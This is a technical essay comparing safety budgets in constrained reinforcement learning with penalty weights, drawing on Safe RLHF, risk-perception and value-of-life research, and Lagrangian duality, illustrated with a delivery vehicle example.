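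Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, analyse this weakness of the standard CMDP. The following example adapts one of theirs by adding a robot and leaving out discounting. The robot starts from one of two places with equal probability and then reaches the same doorway, where a risky action earns 1 unit of reward and adds 1 unit of cost. The limit on future cost is 0 for trips from the first place and 1 for trips from the second. A robot that remembers where it started can obey both limits by taking the risk only on trips from the second place, so its average reward and average cost are both 0.5. A robot that tosses a coin at the doorway has the same averages. A single budget of 0.5 therefore allows both robots, although the coin-tossing robot takes the risk on half of its trips from the first place, where the limit is 0.

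To fix this, Gan and Mandal limit the expected future cost after every history the agent can reach. Their algorithm efficiently finds a nearly optimal policy that meets these limits, if the policy may depend on the past. But the designer has to supply a threshold for every state instead of one for the whole task, which would be hard for someone who already struggled to set one. In practice, a designer could presumably group states into a few classes, such as "near a school" and "elsewhere".

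### One budget for several harms

A designer who puts two kinds of harm under one budget has to add them up. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected amounts of each, the limit is

$$a_1 J_1 + a_2 J_2 \le d$$

One unit of the first harm uses as much of the budget as $a_1/a_2$ units of the second. That ratio is an exchange rate between harms. It doesn't involve reward, but somebody still has to choose it, and counting all incidents equally sets it to 1.

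Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe contact, along with a combined figure. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues used a combined indicator, which is 1 at any step where the robot does something unsafe. In the button tasks, touching a moving obstacle, being in a hazardous area and pressing the wrong button therefore each have a cost of 1 per step, and doing two of these at once still has a cost of 1. Hitting a vase, which represents a fragile object, has no cost in the easier version of the goal task but has the same cost as entering a hazard in the harder version.

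These ratios are harmless in a simulation but would matter on a road. Suppose one style of driving causes three scraped wing mirrors a month, and another causes two scraped mirrors and one injured pedestrian. A budget of three collisions a month allows both. If the second style makes five more deliveries, the vehicle will drive that way.

Separate budgets avoid the problem, which is one reason Roy and colleagues give each behaviour its own limit. The designer then has to know an acceptable level for every harm, including harms too rare for anyone to have an intuition about what that level should be.

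### A learned cost for language models

A program can count a robot's collisions, but it has no comparable way to count the harm in a language model's replies. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) therefore trains a separate "cost model" to score harm and limits the average score. The method builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

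The cost model learns from two kinds of judgement. Annotators first mark each reply as safe or harmful. They then compare replies to the same prompt and decide which is more harmful, separately from which is more helpful. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful reply and $y_l$ the less harmful one, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

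Here $C$ is the cost score, $s$ is +1 for a harmful reply and −1 for a safe one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability. The first term pushes the more harmful reply's score above the other's. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing harmful replies' scores above zero and safe replies' scores below it.

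Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the score of an imaginary reply on the border between safe and harmful. $\sigma(C)$ is the modelled probability that people would judge a reply with score $C$ more harmful than the borderline one. It is 50% at a score of 0, about 5% at −3 and about 95% at 3. The score of a single reply therefore has a meaning that could be explained to an outsider.

The budget is harder to explain. Dai and colleagues would have liked every reply to score zero or less, but they judged this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. They trained the model in three rounds and set the limit at 0 in the first and −3 in the second and third. These numbers appear in a table of training settings, with no reason given. Very different sets of replies have an average of −3:

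| Scores | Average score | Share of harmful replies implied by the scores |
|---|---|---|
| All at −3 | −3 | 5% |
| 90% at −4, 10% at 6 | −3 | 12% |
| 70% at −6, 30% at 4 | −3 | 30% |

The mixtures are invented, and there is no evidence that the trained models behaved like the third row. But the limit would have allowed it, because very safe replies can offset harmful ones when scores go below zero. A collision count can't go below zero, so careful driving can't cancel out a collision.

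The scale was also not fixed, because Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model for each round and, from the second round, added a term that discourages large scores. The two limits of −3 therefore apply to scores from two different cost models. On test data, each model put roughly 15% of replies on the wrong side of zero.

The results were nevertheless good. On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies harmful, and 2.45% after the third round. The share of harmful replies is a natural unit, but Dai and colleagues measured it after training, and nobody could have worked out 2.45% from a limit of −3. With GPT-4 as the judge, their language model also did better than models trained with each of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. This is good evidence for letting an algorithm adjust the weight during training, though it doesn't make the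 limit of −3 any easier to understand.

The cost model also contains exchange rates between harms. A reply counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, which include offensive language, controversial politics, terrorism and child abuse. A risk in any category gets the reply the same "unsafe" label. The comparisons add some information about severity, but only between replies to the same prompt, so annotators don't decide how an insult compares with instructions for making a weapon. Training still produces a ratio between such harms in the cost model, but the designer never sees it as a number.

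Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference. This supports keeping harm separate from reward, as advocates of budgets recommend, even if the resulting harm score has no natural unit.

### Attempts to repair the score

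Some successors keep the learned score but change how the limit works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks guarantees that the trained model will probably meet the limit, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also handle images.

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object to the score itself, reporting that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts more to alarming words than to meaning. For example, it gave a score of 0.80, on the harmful side of zero, to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith because nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick.

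They also argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Five replies to a prompt make ten pairs but have only five labels, so a safe reply could score above zero just because it often lost to even safer ones. This criticism is less convincing for the formula above, which includes the labels of both replies in every pair. If all the replies are safe and the highest score is above zero, each comparison pushes that score up by at most one half, while the accompanying label pushes it down by more than one half. The problem can arise if an implementation counts each label only once, but the locksmith example is a real error either way.

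Pandit and colleagues replace the score with a classifier's estimate of the probability that a reply is harmful, which brings the budget much closer to Roy and colleagues' share of time. If the probabilities are accurate, a limit of 0.02 on their average means about two harmful replies in a hundred, and a safe reply can't offset a harmful one by scoring below zero. What the limit means also depends on what is labelled harmful, which here includes any content that could assist malicious use, whatever the user intended. The classifier agrees with human safety judgements about 92% of the time, so a 2% limit doesn't reliably limit the share of replies that people would judge harmful to 2%. Because the limit applies to the average, it can still be met when most replies on one topic are harmful.

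*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) kept a learned score and applied the budget without retraining the language model. In the simplest version of the method, the model writes several replies to each prompt, and the program returns the one with the highest reward minus a penalty weight times its harm score. The researchers used a small set of sample prompts to find the weight that meets the budget, which was 0.6 for one model. They compared this with a weight of 0, which ignores harm, and a weight of 2.

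The reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project scored the replies very differently depending on the weight. With a weight of 0 the replies were highly harmful, and with a weight of 2 they lost helpfulness for little gain in safety. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same replies, from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and harmlessness, barely changed across the three weights.

Chittepu and colleagues attribute this result to the judge. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models, which suggests that both ratings measured overall quality. They may be right, but then the budget's effect is clear only in scores from models trained in much the same way as the cost model used to set the limit. Human ratings would show whether readers could tell from the replies that the budget had been met.

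## How people answer when asked for limits and for trade-offs

Safety budgets can spare designers a judgement they cannot make only if people are better at stating limits than exchange rates. Psychologists, economists and decision analysts have asked people for both since at least the 1970s, usually about pollution, medicine or road deaths. They have mostly asked for limits and trade-offs in separate studies, so comparing the two requires some inference.

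### How important is safety?

Decision analysts help people choose between options that are good in some ways and bad in others. A common method scores each option on each feature, from 0 for the worst option available to 1 for the best, and adds up the weighted scores:

$$v(a) = \sum_i k_i\, v_i(a)$$

Here $v_i(a)$ is the score of option $a$ on feature $i$, and $k_i$ is the weight of that feature. Because scores always run from 0 to 1, the weight has to reflect the full range between the worst and best options on that feature. If that range narrows, the weight should shrink in proportion.

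Suppose the delivery company thinks a collision is as bad as losing 100 deliveries. Its three driving modes range from 1 to 8 collisions and from 1,000 to 1,600 deliveries a month. Avoiding 7 collisions is worth 700 deliveries, and the modes differ by at most 600 deliveries, so the weights for collisions and deliveries should be in the ratio 7 to 6. If the company then rules out fast driving, which it was never going to choose, the remaining modes differ by 2 collisions and 400 deliveries, so the ratio should fall to 1 to 2. A manager who keeps the old weights unintentionally raises the value of a collision from 100 deliveries to 233, and the vehicle will drive slowly instead of at medium speed.

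*The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993) reports experiments in which participants adjusted their weights too little when the range changed, with both of the methods tested. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) reviews this and similar work using an index that is 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Von Nitzsch and Weber's participants averaged 0.34. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, the range made no difference to the weights.

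The wording of the question matters a great deal, though. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking. The index was 0.12 when people rated how important each feature was, 0.62 when they compared going from worst to best on one feature with going from worst to best on another, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when they said how much of one feature they would give up for a gain in another. The last method is the closest to asking for an exchange rate, and it gave the best results. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against asking a designer "how important is safety?" but much weaker evidence against asking how many deliveries would make up for a collision.

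Monat thinks analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights to the available options. People seem to have a fairly stable idea of how much a feature matters, so the scale should run between the best and worst values they can imagine or have experienced, whatever the options are. For collisions, the ends might be 0 and 20 a month, whether or not fast driving is an option. A weight on a fixed scale amounts to a fixed exchange rate.

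Beattie and Baron found that the range affected the weights only in their sixth experiment, which used deliberately arbitrary scales for leadership and interpersonal skills. Participants had no experience with these scales, so they judged by the options in front of them. Engineers may do something similar when they weigh a collision against points that combine distance, speed and lane-keeping.

Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, identifies 12 important mistakes that people frequently make when they state how much of one thing would make up for having less of another. Keeney also considers sound trade-offs essential to any decision with several objectives, so these mistakes are a reason to ask for trade-offs more carefully rather than to stop asking.

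### Prices that ignore the number harmed

An exchange rate is the amount of reward people would give up to prevent one unit of harm, so it makes sense only if they would give up more to prevent more harm. The best-known evidence that they might not comes from Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. They asked shoppers how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

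| Birds saved | Average offer | Implied price per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

The average offer hardly changed, so the first group offered about 90 times as much per bird as the third. Economists call this scope insensitivity. If a designer answered the same way, the penalty per collision would depend mainly on how many collisions the question mentioned.

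Exxon paid for the research after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when it expected a survey of this kind to help determine the damages it owed. The researchers report that the company had no influence on their methods, but it had an interest in showing that such surveys are unreliable. They also discarded 350 of the 1,205 answers, for reasons such as offers out of proportion to the person's income and answers that weren't numbers.

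Critics of these surveys have said that few other tests ask separate groups about different amounts of harm, but *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, a reply to them, counts more than 30. Some surveys find that people offer more money to prevent a large oil spill than a small one, so scope insensitivity is a risk with this kind of question rather than a fixed trait. Desvousges and colleagues showed each shopper only one number of birds, but a company choosing a collision penalty can ask the same manager about one collision and then about ten, which would make any inconsistency obvious.

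### People who will not name a price

Some people refuse to trade at all. In the bird survey, 8% of answers were "protest" zeros, from people who offered nothing because they objected to the question. Protest zeros made up 12% of answers to a companion survey about oil spills, which also let people name any amount. Another 17% of answers to the bird survey and 16% to the oil-spill survey contained no number.

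Baron and Spranca, in *Protected Values* (1997), used the term "protected values" for values that people say they would not trade for any amount of something else, especially money. People also disapprove of others who consider such trades. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator choosing between paying for a child's operation and spending the money on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of an administrator who deliberated for a long time, even one who eventually paid for the operation.

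These findings explain why a company might prefer to publish a limit on pedestrian injuries rather than a number of deliveries per injured pedestrian. They don't show that the limit would be a better judgement. Somebody who refuses to trade any injuries for deliveries should accept only a budget of zero, because even a budget of one injury a year allows an injury that the vehicle could avoid by staying parked.

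Refusals also depend on how researchers ask. Desvousges and colleagues gave another group a version of the oil-spill survey that named a price and asked whether they would pay it. They had to exclude only 2% of these answers, compared with 32% when people named their own amount. Part of the gap is artificial, because the researchers couldn't tell a protest from an ordinary "no" on the yes-or-no form. Even so, nearly everyone could respond to a particular trade, presumably including many who would not have named an amount themselves.

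### The value of a statistical life

The best argument for exchange rates comes from how US agencies already value reductions in the risk of death, a harm that seems much harder to value than a collision. Their measure, the value of a statistical life, doesn't require anyone to say what a life is worth. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $70 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $7 million.

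Economists find the $70 either by asking people or by observing what they do, for instance how much more employers have to pay for dangerous jobs. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* combines 156 studies from 2009 to 2024, with these results in 2022 US dollars:

| Countries | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $7.6 million | $6.4–8.9 million |
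| United States | $7.2 million | $5.4–8.9 million |
| All high-income | $7.1 million | $5.7–8.6 million |
| Low- and middle-income | $0.9 million | $0.3–1.5 million |

The OECD warns that these figures are preliminary and that governments should adjust them before using them in policy. Still, the averages for rich countries are close together, and the lower average for poorer countries is unsurprising, since people with less money can pay less for safety.

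The averages look more reliable than the studies behind them. When researchers repeated one survey in China after 11 years, the value had risen 25-fold. They thought rising incomes could explain this, but only if the value grows by about 3% for every 1% growth in income, which is high compared with other studies. Researchers may also be less likely to publish low or negative estimates. One attempt to correct for this reduced the average from wage studies by 70–80%, and another reduced the average from surveys by 90%. The OECD made no such correction because it knew of no guidance on valuing the risk of death that recommends one. It also has doubts about the methods for detecting the problem.

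Scope insensitivity can also make people's answers inconsistent. If people would pay $70 to lower their risk of death by either 1 or 2 in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $7 million by the first answer and $3.5 million by the second. *Sensitivity to scope in contingent valuation* describes a survey about cardiac arrest in which researchers tried to prevent this by illustrating the risks with arrays of dots or comparing them to communities of different sizes. People did not offer more for a larger reduction in risk with either aid.

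So the true figure could be several times lower than the published one, perhaps ten times. That error is large for a government deciding whether to build a safer road, but the figure would still be an improvement for a designer of driving rewards. The collision penalty for the intersection car was about 18,000 times too low, even by the standard of a drunk teenage driver. The value of a statistical life also draws on the choices of thousands of people who bear the risk themselves, which is an advantage over any single designer's answer.

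### How safe is safe enough?

Research on limits supports safety budgets less than their advocates might expect. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked 76 people, all members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon or their husbands, about 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. For each one, participants said whether the present risk was acceptable, how many times safer it would have to be, or how many times riskier it could be.

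The researchers' instructions called this "a difficult, if not impossible, task". Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study online with 75 Americans. They split this part over five pages because people in a pilot had found it tiring.

In 1978, participants wanted more safety in half of their judgements, compared with about a quarter in the repeat. Many of the activities had become safer in the meantime, which may explain the difference. But some of the limits in the later answers are odd. In this table, benefit and risk scores are relative to the least beneficial or least risky activity, which scores 10. The acceptable risk is the perceived risk divided by the number in the fourth column.

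| Activity | Perceived benefit | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 26 | 77 | 1.1 | 67.7 |
| Smoking | 13 | 56 | 1.0 | 59.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 60 | 50 | 7.9 | 6.3 |
| Antibiotics | 62 | 20 | 2.3 | 8.5 |

The acceptable risk implied by these answers was more than ten times as high for handguns as for motor vehicles, although participants thought vehicles brought more than twice the benefit. Across all 30 activities, acceptable risk was not significantly related to perceived benefit. In 1978 the two were weakly correlated, at 0.42 and 0.31 in the study's two groups.

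One explanation is that participants' answers reflected their political views. The instructions said that an unacceptable risk calls for serious action, such as legislation, so opposition to gun control might have led someone to call the present risk acceptable. Participants also agreed less about limits than about risks or benefits. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their agreement was 0.50 on benefits, 0.37 on risks, and 0.28 or 0.21, depending on the group, on how far the risks should change.

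Both studies told participants that the ideal risk is zero, and that a risk is acceptable when further safety isn't worth what it would cost. People therefore had to weigh safety against costs nobody had described to them. Sixteen years after the original study, Fischhoff (1994) argued in *Acceptable Risk* that people choose between courses of action rather than accepting risks in isolation. The same driver may take an extra risk to pass a slow car, then put off the trip home until well after the bars have closed because waiting is only a small inconvenience. Fischhoff suggested that it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk".

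This objection is strongest against a single limit for many technologies. A delivery company only has to set a limit for one vehicle on one set of roads, and its managers may know roughly what slower driving would cost. But the more they rely on this knowledge, the more they are judging a trade-off and not only a level of harm.

### Limits for self-driving cars

More recent surveys asked about a limit that a designer might have to set. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), and Liu, Wang and Vincent added 549 in South Korea for *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Participants read descriptions of different levels of risk, such as one road death a year per 10,000 people, and said how readily they would accept each. Some judged the risk from human drivers and others the risk from self-driving cars. The researchers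 then calculated the level of risk that a given share of each group would accept.

| Deaths per 100,000 people a year | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Half would accept, human drivers | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| Half would accept, self-driving cars | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Actual road deaths | 8.5 | 18.8 |

In both countries, people wanted self-driving cars to be about four to five times as safe as human drivers. In China, this multiple was much the same whether the questions gave deaths per person or per kilometre driven. This is probably the most useful result in the research on limits, because it was similar across two countries and two units. The researchers calculated the multiple by comparing groups who had each judged only one kind of car, so no participant proposed it directly.

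The absolute limits are much less useful. Half of the Chinese participants would accept only one-ninetieth of the risk that Chinese roads already pose, and a government that took this literally would have to ban most driving. A regulator could also derive two budgets for self-driving cars from the same survey. Dividing the actual death rate by 4.7, the average multiple for fatal crashes, gives 4 deaths per 100,000 people a year, but the level that half of the participants said they would accept is 80 times lower.

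I suspect the limits came out so low because the participants gave up nothing by rejecting a risk. If reducing risk requires no sacrifice, the sensible limit is zero. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary driving, where people put up with more risk than they call acceptable because they want the benefits of cars. A manager who sets a collision budget before seeing how many deliveries it would prevent is in much the same position.

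Trust also affects the answers. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi that was as safe as the average human driver. Students were less willing to accept the risk if the taxi drove itself, and their lower trust in it accounted for the difference. This may be reasonable, since someone who doubts a safety figure might demand a stricter one to leave a margin for error. But a limit set this way combines judgements about harm and about whether to believe the manufacturer, and the second should change as evidence about the cars accumulates.

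### Choosing between outcomes

None of these researchers asked the same people to set both a limit and an exchange rate for the same harm. An experiment could give managers the delivery problem, ask some for a budget first and others for a rate first, and then check which answer better matched their choices between actual months of driving. Without such a comparison, the evidence on whether people are better at setting limits is indirect and mixed. People gave poor answers to both kinds of question when they had to produce a number without seeing its consequences.

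*Learning to Be Fair* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people about a trade-off without asking them to state a limit or an exchange rate. The question was how a public defender's office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, should distribute free rides to court. Clients who miss a court date may go to jail. In the survey's imaginary district, half the residents were Black and half were white, and Black residents tended to live farther from the courthouse. Their rides cost more, so giving them a larger share meant fewer people would get to court overall.

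The 136 participants saw a chart of several ways to divide the rides, with the results of each, and picked the one they preferred. Most gave up some court appearances so that more rides would go to Black clients. Democrats and Republicans both chose, on average, to give Black clients about half of the rides, but individuals in both parties differed widely. To keep people from favouring whichever options came first, the researchers showed the chart in ascending order to some and descending order to others.

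This kind of choice implies a range of exchange rates. Without having to think of a number, a manager who picks medium driving from the delivery company's three modes shows that they value avoiding a collision at between 40 and 200 deliveries.

The algorithm that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues designed for the rides uses both a budget and an exchange rate. Average spending per client has to stay under a cap, and a penalty weighted by $\lambda$ lowers the score when the office spends more per person on one group than on another. They suggest showing policymakers a series of comparisons and selecting the $\lambda$ that best fits their choices. The survey's answers would need some conversion before they could be used to set $\lambda$, because participants chose shares of rides and the penalty applies to money.

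This method depends on knowing the outcome of each option. The researchers could draw their chart because they had made up the district. The delivery company would have to train its vehicle under several budgets or penalty weights before its managers had outcomes to choose from.

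## The exchange rate a budget implies

A manager who picks medium driving from a chart of outcomes accepts some exchange rate between deliveries and collisions. Critics of safety budgets say the same about a manager who never sees a chart and only writes "at most 3 collisions a month". To state their claim exactly, let $R(d)$ be the most reward that any policy can earn while its expected cost stays within the budget $d$. The graph of $R$ is the trade-off curve. Its slope at $d$, called the budget's shadow price, is the extra reward available for each extra unit of harm allowed. The critics rely mainly on the fact that this slope is also a penalty weight under which the best policy within the budget is optimal.

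### Counting how often each action occurs

The proof needs a description of policies that makes reward and cost simple sums. Probabilities of actions don't do this, because an action taken now changes which states the agent meets later. The standard solution is to describe a policy by how often it produces each pair of state $s$ and action $a$, a quantity called the occupancy measure:

$$\nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

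The factor $1-\gamma$ makes all the values add up to 1. Expected reward is now a weighted sum of the rewards $r(s,a)$, expected cost is the same weighted sum of the costs $c(s,a)$, and the CMDP becomes a linear programme, a problem in which the objective and every constraint are plain sums:

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

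$$\sum_a \nu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\nu(s',a') \quad\text{for every } s$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ is the probability of reaching $s$ from $s'$ after action $a'$. The last line allows the agent to be in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. As *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains, every $\nu$ that satisfies these conditions comes from a policy that chooses $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\nu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\nu(s,a')$.

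For the delivery vehicle, the occupancy measure is just the share of the month that it spends in each mode:

$$\max\ 1000\,x_{\text{slow}} + 1400\,x_{\text{medium}} + 1600\,x_{\text{fast}} \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{\text{slow}} + 3\,x_{\text{medium}} + 8\,x_{\text{fast}} \le d$$

The shares can't be negative and, together with the time spent parked, they add up to 1.

The average of two occupancy measures is another occupancy measure. The agent can therefore reach every point on the straight line between any two points on the trade-off curve, so the curve never falls below such a line. This makes the curve concave, which means that each extra unit of permitted harm adds at most as much reward as the one before.

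### Turning the budget into a price

Now replace the hard limit with a charge. The Lagrangian is a score that charges the policy $\lambda$ for each unit of cost above the budget and credits it $\lambda$ for each unit below:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The number $\lambda$ is called a multiplier. A policy that keeps to the budget never pays the charge, so its score is at least its true reward. The highest score that any policy can reach is therefore at least $R(d)$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. With a budget of 2 collisions, the delivery vehicle's highest scores are:

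| Multiplier | Modes with the highest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | Medium and fast | 1,360 |
| 100 | Medium | 1,300 |
| 200 | Slow and medium | 1,200 |
| 300 | Slow | 1,300 |
| 1,000 | Parked and slow | 2,000 |

Every score in the last column is an upper limit on the deliveries possible with 2 collisions. The lowest is 1,200, at a multiplier of 200, and the vehicle can reach it by driving slowly for half the month and at medium speed for the other half.

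The two numbers agree because the trade-off curve is concave. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) used this concavity to prove that the lowest such score equals $R(d)$ whenever rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within the budget.

Let $\lambda^*$ be the multiplier that gives the lowest score, and change the budget from $d$ to $d'$. Every policy's score changes by $\lambda^*(d'-d)$, so the highest score becomes $R(d)+\lambda^*(d'-d)$. That is still an upper limit on what the agent can earn, so

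$$R(d') \le R(d) + \lambda^*(d'-d) \quad\text{for every budget } d'$$

The right-hand side is a straight line whose slope is the multiplier $\lambda^*$, or shadow price. The line touches the trade-off curve at $d$ and never goes below it. Where the curve is smooth, the tangent is the only such line, so $\lambda^* = R'(d)$.

Where the curve has a corner, several lines fit, and $\lambda^*$ can be the slope of any of them. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (2024) proves this more general version.

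The exchange rate a budget implies is measured in reward per unit of whatever the budget limits. *CLAUSE* (2025) describes a system that answers questions by searching a network of linked facts, with separate budgets for the facts it looks at, the steps it takes and the text it processes. Each budget has its own exchange rate, called a multiplier, such as the accuracy gained per extra step. In *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), where a program decides which measurements to buy, the exchange rate is information per dollar.

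### Staying strictly within the budget

The requirement that some policy stays strictly within the budget is known as Slater's condition, and it keeps the price finite. Suppose a policy $\pi_0$ costs less than $d$. Its reward can't lie above the straight line from the proof, which gives

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{R(d) - J_r(\pi_0)}{d - J_c(\pi_0)}$$

For the delivery vehicle, $\pi_0$ can be the policy of staying parked, which makes no deliveries and causes no collisions. The exchange rate at a budget of 2 is then at most 1,200/2 = 600, and the actual rate is 200. *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar bound for problems with several budgets.

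A budget of zero fails the condition, because no policy has fewer than zero collisions. Any weight of 1,000 or more keeps the vehicle parked, so the exchange rate has no upper limit. In other problems, no finite exchange rate corresponds to a budget of zero. For example, if the most deliveries possible were $1000\sqrt{d}$, the slope would be $500/\sqrt{d}$, which grows without limit as the budget approaches zero. Someone who insists on zero harm and would give up any amount of reward for it can therefore deny having named an exchange rate.

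The implied exchange rate is positive only if the budget binds. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) tests for this by checking whether the policy that always spends the most would exceed the budget. This is reasonable for marketing, where more spending presumably brings more sales, but more harm doesn't necessarily bring more reward. For collisions, the right test is whether the policy with the highest reward exceeds the budget. A delivery vehicle that hits every parked car would exceed any sensible budget, but it would also make few deliveries, so ruling it out sacrifices no reward.

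The implied exchange rate is also more accurate for small changes to the budget than for large ones. Suppose the company tightens its budget from 4 collisions to 2. The rate is 40 deliveries per collision at the old budget and 200 at the new one, so the company loses between 80 and 400 deliveries. The actual loss is 240.

### Prices for the delivery vehicle

The table gives the implied exchange rate at several budgets, in deliveries per collision. The last two columns show what happens if the vehicle has to use a single mode all month.

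| Budget | Deliveries, with mixing | Price, with mixing | Best single mode | Weights that favour that mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 or more | Parked | 1,000 or more |
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 to 1,000 | Slow | 200 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 200 | Slow | 200 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 40 to 200 | Medium | 40 to 200 |
| 4 | 1,440 | 40 | Medium | 40 to 200 |
| 8 | 1,600 | 0 to 40 | Fast | 0 to 40 |
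| 10 | 1,600 | 0 | Fast | 0 to 40 |

If the vehicle can mix driving modes over the month, most budgets imply a single exchange rate, except at the corners of the curve, where it uses one mode all month. At a budget of 3, allowing one more collision adds 40 deliveries, while allowing one fewer loses 200, so any exchange rate between 40 and 200 deliveries per collision leads to medium driving. A budget above 8 doesn't constrain the vehicle, so raising it further adds no deliveries.

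At a corner, a program that solves the problem may return any of the multipliers that fit. If it returns 150 at a budget of 3, the company would be wrong to conclude that a fourth collision would bring 150 more deliveries. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) warns that a multiplier is only an upper bound on the shadow price in such cases, and recommends using the smallest one. Here the smallest is 40, the number of extra deliveries a fourth collision would bring.

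Without mixing, the trade-off curve is a staircase, so its slope is a poor guide to the exchange rate. Loosening the budget from 4 to 5 adds no deliveries, but loosening it from 7 to 8 adds 200. It is more useful to ask which weights would have led to the same driving. All budgets from 3 up to just under 8 produce medium driving, so an outsider who sees the company's budget and its vehicle can conclude only that the company's choice is consistent with an exchange rate between 40 and 200.

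Companies may have good reasons not to mix. Randomised decisions can be hard to explain or reproduce, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out, and hard to justify to a pedestrian injured when the vehicle happened to draw fast mode. But an agent can often mix without randomness. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses the fact that the trade-off curve is concave even for policies that never randomise, provided no single state has a positive probability of occurring. The vehicle could drive fast whenever the last digit of a precise temperature reading is 0 or 1, and at medium speed otherwise, which gives the same averages as the mix for a budget of 4.

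A budget implies a single exchange rate between reward and harm, however many kinds of incident count towards it. *UtilityBench* (2026) lets a language model decline to answer questions, but a shared budget limits how many answerable questions it can decline. This is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each unnecessary refusal, and the penalty is the same for every question because the budget counts them all equally. Likewise, a company that puts scraped mirrors and injured pedestrians under one collision budget implicitly treats avoiding either one as worth the same number of deliveries.

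### A weight implies a level of harm

The critics' argument also works in reverse. Suppose $\pi_w$ is the best policy under a penalty weight $w$, and compare it with any policy $\pi$ that causes no more harm:

$$J_r(\pi) \le J_r(\pi_w) + w\,\big(J_c(\pi) - J_c(\pi_w)\big) \le J_r(\pi_w)$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi_w$ has the highest score under the weight, and the second because $\pi$ causes no more harm than $\pi_w$. So $\pi_w$ is also the best policy for a designer who sets the budget at the harm $\pi_w$ causes. A company that sets a weight of 100 has in effect chosen a budget of 3 collisions.

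Everett published this result in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, and called the method "fail-safe" because any solution found with a multiplier solves some constrained problem. The proof doesn't need mixing, a concave curve or a policy strictly within the budget. So a weight always implies a level of harm, but the critics' converse, that a budget implies a matching weight, holds only under certain conditions.

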